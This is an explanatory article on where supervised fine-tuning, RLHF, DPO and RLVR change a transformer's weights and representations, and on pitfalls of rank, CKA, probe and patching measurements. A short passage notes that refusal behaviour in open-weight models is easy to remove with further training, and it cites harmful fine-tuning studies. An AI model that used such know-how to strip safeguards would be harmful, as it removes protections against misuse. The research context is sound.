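# Where in the network different post-training methods make their changes

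## What is post-training, and which parts of the network can it change?

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it, and its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict large amounts of text. Post-training then adjusts them so that the model follows instructions, solves problems or declines harmful requests.

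Developers have several post-training methods, and researchers have begun to map which weights each method changes and in which layers. This is useful to know because when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further and perhaps undo what the developer put in. A behaviour located in a few layers might be easier or harder to remove than one spread across the whole network. We can't tell which by intuition, and we need some vocabulary to state the question precisely.

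### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them removes it.

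A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

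The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, is a convenient specimen. Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024), a paper on training memory, lists the shapes of the seven large matrices that every layer contains:

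| Matrix | Block | Input → output | Parameters | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Attention | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8 million | What a token looks for |
| Key | Attention | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2 million | What a token offers for matching |
| Value | Attention | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2 million | What a token passes on |
| Output | Attention | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8 million | Writes the result to the stream |
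| Gate | MLP | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7 million | Controls how strongly each neuron fires |
| Up | MLP | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7 million | Supplies the values that the gate scales |
| Down | MLP | 14,336 → 4,096 | 58.7 million | Writes the result to the stream |

The key and value matrices are narrower because the model has 32 attention heads (units that attend in parallel) but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set (Meta's Llama Team, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*).

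The MLP holds about 81% of a layer's parameters, so even if training changed every weight in the layer by the same amount, a count of changed weights would make it look as if training had favored the MLP. The embedding table and the output matrix add 525 million parameters each, bringing the model's total to about 8.03 billion.

### From pretraining to a finished model

Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model has learned a great deal but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the usual order of post-training as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on human preferences, then reinforcement learning.

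Post-training pipelines vary in practice. The Llama Team ran several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and avoided more complex reinforcement learning algorithms because it considered them less stable and harder to scale. It also added safety measures during post-training. By contrast, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), recent systems increasingly combine these methods.

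Post-training can take far less computation than pretraining. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Yet human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

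### What each method optimises

In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example answers token by token. It minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is the pretraining loss on different data, usually counted on the answer alone.

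**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** starts from people's rankings of answers. Developers fit a separate reward model $r$ to predict those rankings, then train the language model to write answers that score well. A penalty keeps it near a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

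The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises it. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is often used to maximise the objective. It raises the probability of answers that score higher than predicted by a second network, the critic, and limits the incentive to change the model much in a single update.

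**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** reaches for the same target without a reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. One can solve that expression for the reward and put the result into the rule that turns reward differences into predicted preferences. A term that depends only on the prompt cancels within each pair, leaving a loss on preferred answers $y^+$ and rejected answers $y^-$:

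$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no new answers during training.

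ORPO and KTO are two related methods. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. KTO trains on individual answers labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need paired answers.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big], \qquad R(x,y) = 1 \text{ if } y \text{ passes the check, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

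Some runs keep the KL penalty and others drop it. In the coding experiments in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), the strictest reward is 1 only if a program passes every test. The common algorithm here is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which removes PPO's critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each one with the group's average.

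GRPO is also used outside RLVR. The training runs in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO with scores from 0 to 9 assigned by another language model. The label "reinforcement learning" is used even more loosely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counts DPO, ORPO and KTO as reinforcement learning algorithms, although its table lists all three as offline. A claim about what "RL" does to a network may therefore rest partly on methods that never sample from the model.

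### Objective, parameterisation and goal

None of these formulas refers to a particular layer or matrix. Training computes how the loss responds to each trainable weight and adjusts each one slightly in response, so where the change ends up is a result of the training run.

Engineers also choose which parameters training can change. This choice, called the parameterisation, is separate from the objective. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small update alongside them. Either method can be used with any of the objectives above. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, ran reinforcement learning through a LoRA adapter on seven matrices in each of 40 layers.

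The goal is the behaviour the developer wants, such as refusal. A developer can train a model to refuse using SFT on example refusals, DPO pairs that rank a refusal above a harmful answer, or a reward for declining, and can do each with full fine-tuning or LoRA.

Every run has an objective, a parameterisation and a goal, but papers often name only one of them in the title. Where LoRA acts is partly a matter of configuration, since the engineer chooses the matrices before training begins. Finding where refusal training acts requires examining the trained model, and the result may depend on which objective and parameterisation the developer used.

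This makes comparisons easy to misread. If a LoRA run on refusals changes different layers from a full GRPO run on mathematics, the difference could come from any of the three. Zheng and colleagues sensibly require that two trained models being compared share a starting point and differ in one controlled respect. For each model size and coding setting, their runs began from the same SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and only the strictness of the tests varied. Much of the other evidence doesn't meet this standard, because it comes from models that companies and laboratories happened to release. Mukherjee and colleagues, who analysed such releases, note that the exact training configurations were not always available.

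### Why open weights make this practical

A company that serves a model only through its own website controls what further training the model gets. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can train the model on new data, with a new objective and for a new goal. That training can change any of the weights, including those that produce refusals.

Small groups can get the hardware needed for post-training. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* reports that training all the weights of Llama 3 8B with a standard optimiser took about 75 gigabytes of memory at its peak: 15 for the weights, 15 for the gradients and 45 for the optimiser. One 80-gigabyte graphics card can hold that. Türkoğlu reports that QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 gigabytes. A model's tendency to refuse requests has proved especially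 easy to remove with further training.

Meta published both the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3, so outside researchers can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what post-training changed.

### Three meanings of "where"

In the most literal sense, the location of a post-training change is where the weights changed. For each matrix, the update is $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$, and researchers can measure its size layer by layer. This measurement is purely descriptive. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of a medical model, warns that a large update in a component does not establish that the component causes the behaviour.

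A second sense concerns representations, the vectors that pass through the residual stream. Researchers feed identical prompts to the model before and after training and compare the vectors at each layer. In a worked example in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), the early layers kept their structure and the largest divergence came at layer 22, the third from last. A small change to the weights at layer 5 can grow as it passes through later layers and show most clearly near the top, so layer 22 is not necessarily where training changed the weights most. In *The Weight of Silence*, by contrast, reinforcement learning changed the weights but not the representations that served as the model's silent "thoughts".

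The third sense is causal and concerns which computation produces the behaviour, which takes an intervention to find out. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of intervention on pairs of Llama models, one pretrained and the other tuned to follow instructions. They first found a direction in the residual stream that marks the presence of an instruction, such as one to answer in capital letters. Then they transplanted one component at a time from the tuned model into the pretrained one and measured how much of the gap between the models along that direction each transplant closed. Transplanting activations (activation patching) pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while transplanting weights pointed to MLP neurons in the early layers.

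Further tests on the capital-letters task help explain the mismatch. Disabling the middle-layer heads badly hurt performance. Restoring only those heads recovered little of it, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Most likely, the neurons create the signal and the heads pass it on. However, Sun and colleagues call the neurons only "candidate" sources, and they studied only the six instruction types for which they could find a reliable direction.

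For refusal, too, the layers where weights change can differ from those where an intervention restores the behaviour. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning changed weights in layers 18 to 31, among others, but restoring the original activations at a single depth brought refusal back. Barez and colleagues point out that even when a direction steers a model towards or away from refusal, the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

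The causal location of a behaviour may not be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers where a model recalls a fact, and then edited the weights at various layers to alter that fact. Once the choice of layer was accounted for, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the relationship between tracing results and editing success depends on the model in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

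## How is the location of a change measured, and when do the measurements mislead?

Researchers locate a post-training change by comparing the model's weights before and after training, comparing its internal activations, or intervening on the model as it runs. All three methods give a number for each layer, but these numbers are easy to overinterpret. The best evidence of this comes from studies in which part of a familiar pattern disappeared when researchers added a control.

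### The size and direction of an update

The simplest measure is the relative norm of the weight update in layer $\ell$:

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F}{\|W_\ell\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the norm of the change by the norm of the original weights makes a large MLP matrix roughly comparable with a small attention matrix. The developers of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, published a checkpoint after each training stage. For this model, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports a relative norm of 9.8% for SFT, 0.4% for DPO and 0.3% for reinforcement learning.

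To compare two updates, researchers write each as one long vector, here $a$ and $b$, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Random updates to a matrix with hundreds of thousands of entries almost always have a cosine very near 0, so even a small value can be meaningful. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, twice on instruction data with different seeds and samples, and the two updates had a cosine of 0.189. The cosine between an update from instruction data and one from Wikipedia text was 0.006.

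The cosine between two full sets of weights is also a quick check that one model was trained from the other. Altaf found that the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model. The SFT version had actually been trained from a late pretraining checkpoint, published on a separate branch. Subtracting the main release would have given a meaningless $\Delta W$, and the rank measures below would not have revealed the mistake.

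### Rank, and why there are so many versions of it

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits an update into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes to one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The rank is the number of nonzero strengths. Full fine-tuning changes almost every matrix at full rank by this definition, so researchers use less strict measures. Several use each direction's share of the update's energy, $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$. The table gives five measures as fractions of the maximum possible rank, with Altaf's averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B. "Noise" is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

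| Measure | Definition | SFT | DPO | DPO, half the pairs swapped | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of $\sigma_i \ge 0.01\,\sigma_1$ | 0.973 | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.996 |
| Effective rank | $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy (in natural logarithms) of each singular value's share of their sum | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.928 |
| 90% energy rank | Smallest $k$ with $\sum_{i \le k} p_i \ge 0.9$ | 0.541 | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.716 |
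| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 0.381 | 0.295 | 0.304 | 0.754 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2 = 1/p_1$ | 0.097 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.436 |

The SFT update is almost indistinguishable from noise by the threshold count, but 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Both measurements are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The threshold count weights every direction above the cutoff equally, while stable rank depends heavily on the strongest.

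### Equal norm, different rank, different effect

Suppose a matrix $W$ is the 4 × 4 identity, which passes its input through unchanged, and consider two updates:

$$A = \mathrm{diag}(2,0,0,0), \qquad B = \mathrm{diag}(1,1,1,1)$$

The updates $A$ and $B$ both have a Frobenius norm of 2, but $A$ has rank 1 and $B$ has rank 4. For the input $(1,1,1,1)$, the original output is $(1,1,1,1)$. Adding $A$ changes it to $(3,1,1,1)$, and adding $B$ changes it to $(2,2,2,2)$.

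If the next step rescales the vector to a fixed length, it removes $B$'s change, which altered only the length, but not $A$'s. However, $A$ has no effect on the input $(0,1,0,0)$. The effect of an update therefore depends on which inputs reach the matrix and on what happens to the output afterwards. Replacing $A$ with $-A$ gives $(-1,1,1,1)$ for the first input. The two updates have the same norm and rank, and of the weight measures so far, only the cosine distinguishes them.

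Altaf tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, whose weights post-training had changed by 12.7% of their norm. The base model solved 59.5% of the grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, and the instruct model, in its own chat format, solved 64.5%. When Altaf instead added a random update with the same norm as the real one to each matrix of the base model, accuracy fell to between 4% and 5%. A second kind of random update kept the real update's singular values and randomised only the directions, and accuracy still fell to 5.8%. The norm and singular values therefore did not determine whether an update improved the model or damaged it.

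That comparison is slightly uneven because the prompt formats differed. With the base model's prompt, the real update scored only 19.9%, largely because many answers hit the length limit. Among the answers that finished, 42% were correct with the real update, compared with 7–8% with the random updates.

### Which claims about rank survive a noise baseline

Altaf's main experiment tested whether the shape of an update reveals what a model learned. Altaf trained all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on four kinds of data: 10,000 instruction examples, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with their words in random order. The optimiser settings and number of training tokens were the same for each model. Altaf repeated the runs on the first three kinds of data with new seeds and data samples, and stored the weights at high enough precision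 that rounding couldn't erase small changes.

Instruction tuning didn't give the update a distinctive shape. On Qwen, the stable ranks of the updates from training on instructions, Wikipedia and code were 0.097, 0.093 and 0.094. On SmolLM2 the stable ranks varied more with the data, but the one for instructions fell between the other two. The scrambled text produced the most concentrated update on both models, and Altaf doesn't know why.

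The preference test started from the Qwen SFT model. One run applied DPO to 10,000 preference pairs. A control run used the same prompts, answers and amount of training, but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, so there was no consistent preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, while the control did so 51% of the time, about chance. Yet the two updates had the same norm and, as the table shows, nearly identical ranks.

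Their directions did differ. Two real DPO runs had a cosine similarity of 0.084 with each other, while the second run had a cosine similarity of 0.001 with the control. The second run shared as few training pairs with the first run as with the control. Comparing the 16 strongest directions without regard to sign missed this difference, giving an overlap of 0.28 between the real runs and 0.27 between the first run and the control. Swapping the two responses in a pair reverses its training signal, so a measure that ignores sign is a poor choice here.

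Fine-tuning updates have nearly full rank, meaning they change the weights in almost every available direction, as Mukherjee and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning and preference methods. Random noise does this too, but Altaf found that updates were more concentrated than noise in all 13 released pairs of models examined, which had up to 8 billion parameters. The updates' stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than the value for noise.

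The claim that concentration is a signature of alignment does not hold up. A small change in the effective rank of the full weight matrix $W$ also doesn't show that post-training is superficial, contrary to an argument by Wu and colleagues (2025). In Qwen3-0.6B, real post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13%, but the random update that destroyed the model's arithmetic changed it by only 0.5%.

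Rank measures can also mislead when researchers compare components, because they depend on a matrix's dimensions as well as on training. A random $m \times n$ matrix has a stable rank of about $mn/(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2$. As a share of the maximum, that is 0.25 for Qwen's square query matrices and about 0.53 for its narrow key and value matrices. The SFT update's normalized stable rank varied little with depth, from 0.091 to 0.103 across the four quarters of the network.

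Altaf's own training runs were small, and the preference result comes from one model and one swapped run. This evidence is enough to reject concentration as a reliable marker of preference learning, but not to show that preferences never affect rank.

### Comparing representations

To measure changes in representations, researchers run the same $n$ inputs through both models and collect the activations at one layer in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. The most common score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks:

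$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

CKA compares the pattern of similarities among inputs. If two prompts have similar activations before training and dissimilar ones afterwards, the score falls. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by a constant leaves the score unchanged. This is useful for comparing networks trained from different starting points, which may hold the same information in different coordinates, but it can hide a change made by fine-tuning. If training rotates the activations at one layer and leaves the later weights unchanged, those weights receive different inputs, but CKA at that layer is still 1.

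Ordinary CKA can also be high for unrelated representations when the activations have more dimensions than there are inputs. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports this problem and uses a corrected estimator instead. A comparison that uses a few hundred prompts and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide meets this condition. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that a popular estimator also has a bias that grows with the number of dimensions the representation actually uses.

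CKA can also understate how similar two representations are. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a test in which moving the activations for a single input cut the CKA of two initially identical representations almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. A CKA of 0.9 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in behaviour.

Procrustes distance is a useful second opinion. After scaling $X$ and $Y$ to norm 1, one finds the rotation $R^*$ that best aligns them and measures the remaining gap:

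$$\Delta_P = \|X - YR^*\|_F$$

Procrustes distance runs from 0 to $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The same change can appear to be in different places depending on whether it is measured by CKA or Procrustes distance. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, and measured change at seven depths. By CKA, essentially all of the change was in the final layer. By Procrustes distance, only about 56% of the summed change was there in the standard next-token run.

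**Linear probes** test for specific information. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations $h_\ell$ at one layer, such as

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w^\top h_\ell + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. High accuracy on new prompts shows that a linear rule can recover the information at that layer. It doesn't show that the model uses it. Depth matters a great deal: in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), changing the layer of the language model BERT strongly affected probe accuracy, while changing the random seed had little effect. Probes from two models are therefore comparable only at matching layers.

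Erasing information is a stronger test than checking whether it is readable. Billa removed the direction that best separated negated from ordinary sentences in BERT. Negation was readable both at layer 6 and in the deeper layers. Removing the direction at layer 6 cut accuracy on a language inference task from 59% to 45.7%, but removing it at the deeper layers slightly improved accuracy on average.

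**Crosscoders** look for individual features that post-training added or removed. They learn one sparse dictionary for two models, here a base model $A$ and its post-trained version $B$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b), \qquad \hat h_A = D_A f, \qquad \hat h_B = D_B f$$

Training makes $\hat h_A$ and $\hat h_B$ match the real activations while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry is a feature with one output vector in $D_A$ and another in $D_B$. If the vector is long for the post-trained model and near zero for the base model, post-training may have created the feature. But the sparsity penalty can also shrink a weak but real base-model vector to zero, which makes a shared feature look new. Researchers need to check such features against the base model's activations, and intervene on them to find out whether they affect behaviour.

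### Does change really grow towards the output?

Studies often find that fine-tuning changes later layers most. Billa tested this in 240 runs on 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, Billa passed 290 inputs through the model before and after training, measured the change at seven depths and fitted a straight line to the measurements. A positive slope means the change tends to grow towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs on nine models.

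That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 190 runs cover just five training setups. One setup froze the bottom half of the network, which almost guarantees a positive slope, and another gave later layers higher learning rates. The slope was still positive with equal learning rates, so these choices don't explain the whole pattern. A positive slope also doesn't mean that the change grows steadily with depth. When Billa trained Pythia-160M with SimCSE, an objective for producing sentence vectors, Procrustes distance peaked at 1.18 in the middle of the network and was only 0.57 at the output, yet the fitted slope was one of Pythia's steepest.

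Later layers might change more simply because training takes larger steps there. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each optimiser step:

$$\Delta W_\ell \;\leftarrow\; \tau\,\frac{\|W_\ell\|}{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}\,\Delta W_\ell, \qquad \tau = 0.001$$

Every layer then moved by 0.1% of its own norm per step, in the direction the optimiser had chosen. This control equalises the relative size of the weight changes, but not the gradients. The table shows the Procrustes slopes for each model's original pretraining objective. The MLP receives the attention block's output in a sequential block, but receives the same input as attention in a parallel block.

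| Model | Block type | Standard slope | Slope with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Across all objectives, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for the smaller sequential models, but clearly did so in only 2 of 8 for the parallel models. At about 1.3 billion parameters, where there was one model of each type, the order reversed, so block type alone can't explain the difference.

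The equal-step runs also changed the representations much more. In the middle of Pythia-160M, Procrustes distance rose from 0.09 to 0.96 on ordinary next-token training. The slope there may have vanished partly because the control pushed the network much further from its starting point. With SimCSE, the slope disappeared in all four small next-token models. Billa's related explanation is that the early layers received almost no training signal, so the control amplified mostly noise.

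A surviving slope is also ambiguous, because each layer's activations include the effects of changes in earlier layers. Change could therefore accumulate with depth even if every layer's weights moved equally. Billa's results show that step size accounts for some of the pattern in some models, but none of the runs used instruction tuning or RLHF, so the results don't show how far this applies to post-training.

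### Finding a behaviour is different from finding where to edit it

Activation patching tests causes directly. One version, causal tracing, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the tokens that name the subject cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the clean activation $v_{t,\ell}$, from token $t$ and layer $\ell$, into the noisy run and measures how much of the answer returns:

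$$\text{Effect}_{t,\ell} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy prompt}, v_{t,\ell}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy prompt})$$

A large effect shows that the copied activation carries enough information to restore the answer, but earlier layers, rather than the weights at layer $\ell$, may have written that information to the residual stream. Patching between a base model and its post-trained version has the same limitation, as experiments by Sun and colleagues illustrated.

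*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found in 2023 that tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict whether editing that layer will succeed. It tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Its main editing method, ROME, makes a rank-one change to a single MLP down projection. ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the probability of a chosen false answer at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13.

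One possible reason is that many layers can write to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override information that others supplied. The edit can therefore change the outcome even if it is outside the path where tracing finds that the information normally travels. The study covered short factual prompts and edits to MLP layers, so its numbers don't transfer directly to refusal or reasoning.

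A successful edit also doesn't prove that the behaviour was located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) argues that a proper test needs the effect of the best possible intervention at a location, not just one that works. A precise location doesn't guarantee an effective edit either. Researchers at the University of Toronto traced the grammatical number of words such as "this" and "these" to just two neurons. Editing neurons found in this way shifted the model's probabilities, but not enough to change its choices.

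Which components are important can also change during fine-tuning. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes through SFT on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, using patching to score the connections between weight matrices. Connections involving attention shifted much more than those involving MLPs. They then trained only 800 components that had mattered for a task before fine-tuning, or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model and preserved another skill, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones.

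The located components did somewhat better than random ones when the aim was to remove biological knowledge. Forgetting, measured as one minus accuracy, was 0.736 for the located components and 0.716 for the random ones. For a pattern-copying skill that relies on attention, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to MLP-held knowledge staying in place during training, but a two-point gap is weak evidence for that. Choosing components from a model that had already completed the fine-tuning gave a clear advantage on arithmetic, but it required doing the fine-tuning first.

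## Where does supervised fine-tuning change the network?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes almost every weight in a language model, usually by a small amount. Several studies find the largest changes near the output, although changes closer to the middle correlate better with improvement. The best-supported finding is that most of the structure from pretraining survives.

### The largest changes are not the most informative

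In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) completed 1,059 of 1,070 planned fine-tuning runs; the other 11 ran out of memory. They used 12 base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, built mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese. The ten training datasets were in English and covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. The standard run used 1,000 examples. They tested the fine-tuned models on 12 benchmarks and reported mainly on ten of the base models, because the other two had evaluation problems.

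For each layer, Harada and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved from the base model and how strongly that movement correlated with the gain in accuracy across fine-tuned models. The movement grew towards the output, but the correlation peaked about 60% of the way through the network.

The two curves can differ because a correlation depends on how a quantity varies between runs, not on its average size. Suppose the last layer moves by about 10 units in every run, while a middle layer moves by 2 units in poor runs and 4 in good ones. The last layer changes most, but only the middle layer's movement correlates with how well the run turned out. The study did include poor runs, since training on FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered scores on most benchmarks.

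Harada and colleagues explain the 60% figure in terms of representations. At every layer, they took the last-token vector from each of 9,974 prompts and estimated the vectors' intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe them. Fine-tuning barely changed this dimension in the lower half of the network. From about 60% of depth onwards, it was higher in the fine-tuned models than in their base models, except for Yi-1.5-9B. Harada and colleagues conclude that changes in the middle layers expand the space the model uses to represent its inputs.

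The depths match, but this is still a correlation. Some datasets might move the middle layers more and also raise scores for an unrelated reason. One possible reason is how well the base model already predicts the training text, which strongly predicted improvement in these runs. Separating the explanations would require controlling which layers can change.

### Stable layers can still be the best ones to train

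Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of that kind in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because they include versions trained with SFT alone. They call the layers between 20% and 80% of depth stable and the final layers sensitive, which seems at first to contradict the 60% result.

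"Stable" here refers mostly to representations. In the 64-layer OLMo 2 32B, the CKA between the base and fine-tuned models stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end. The average activation moved by less than 1 unit through most of the network and by more than 12 at the last layer.

The weight changes followed a similar pattern. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B themselves, the change per layer rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. However, they measured only the four attention matrices, not the MLP, and they didn't divide by the size of the original weights. If the original weights were larger near the output, that would account for some of the rise.

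To find out which layers are worth training, one study split each network into five equal segments and attached LoRA adapters to only some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Depth of the best segments | Best segments | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 20–40% | 37.5% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 20–80% | 30% | 27% |
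| OLMo 2 32B | 20–60% | 32% | 29% |

Training only the first fifth or only the last fifth of the layers worked badly. The 13B model scored 22% with adapters in only the first fifth. The 1B model scored 13.5% with adapters in only the last fifth, compared with 19% when all its layers had them.

So the two studies agree once the size of a change is separated from its usefulness. Both find the largest changes near the output, and both find that the middle of the network matters more for performance. Gradient descent can produce this pattern because a weight's effect on the training loss needn't match its effect on new problems.

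They don't agree on where in the middle, though. A peak at 60% of depth lies outside the best segment for OLMo 2 7B, and the best region differs between the three OLMo models. The gains may also be overstated, because Zhao and colleagues compared the best of several configurations with a single baseline. The 32B model scored below the 7B one, so the set-up probably didn't suit every model. Swapping blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions had tiny effects. On the MMLU knowledge test, swapping the first or last fifth of OLMo 2 13B lowered the score by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3.

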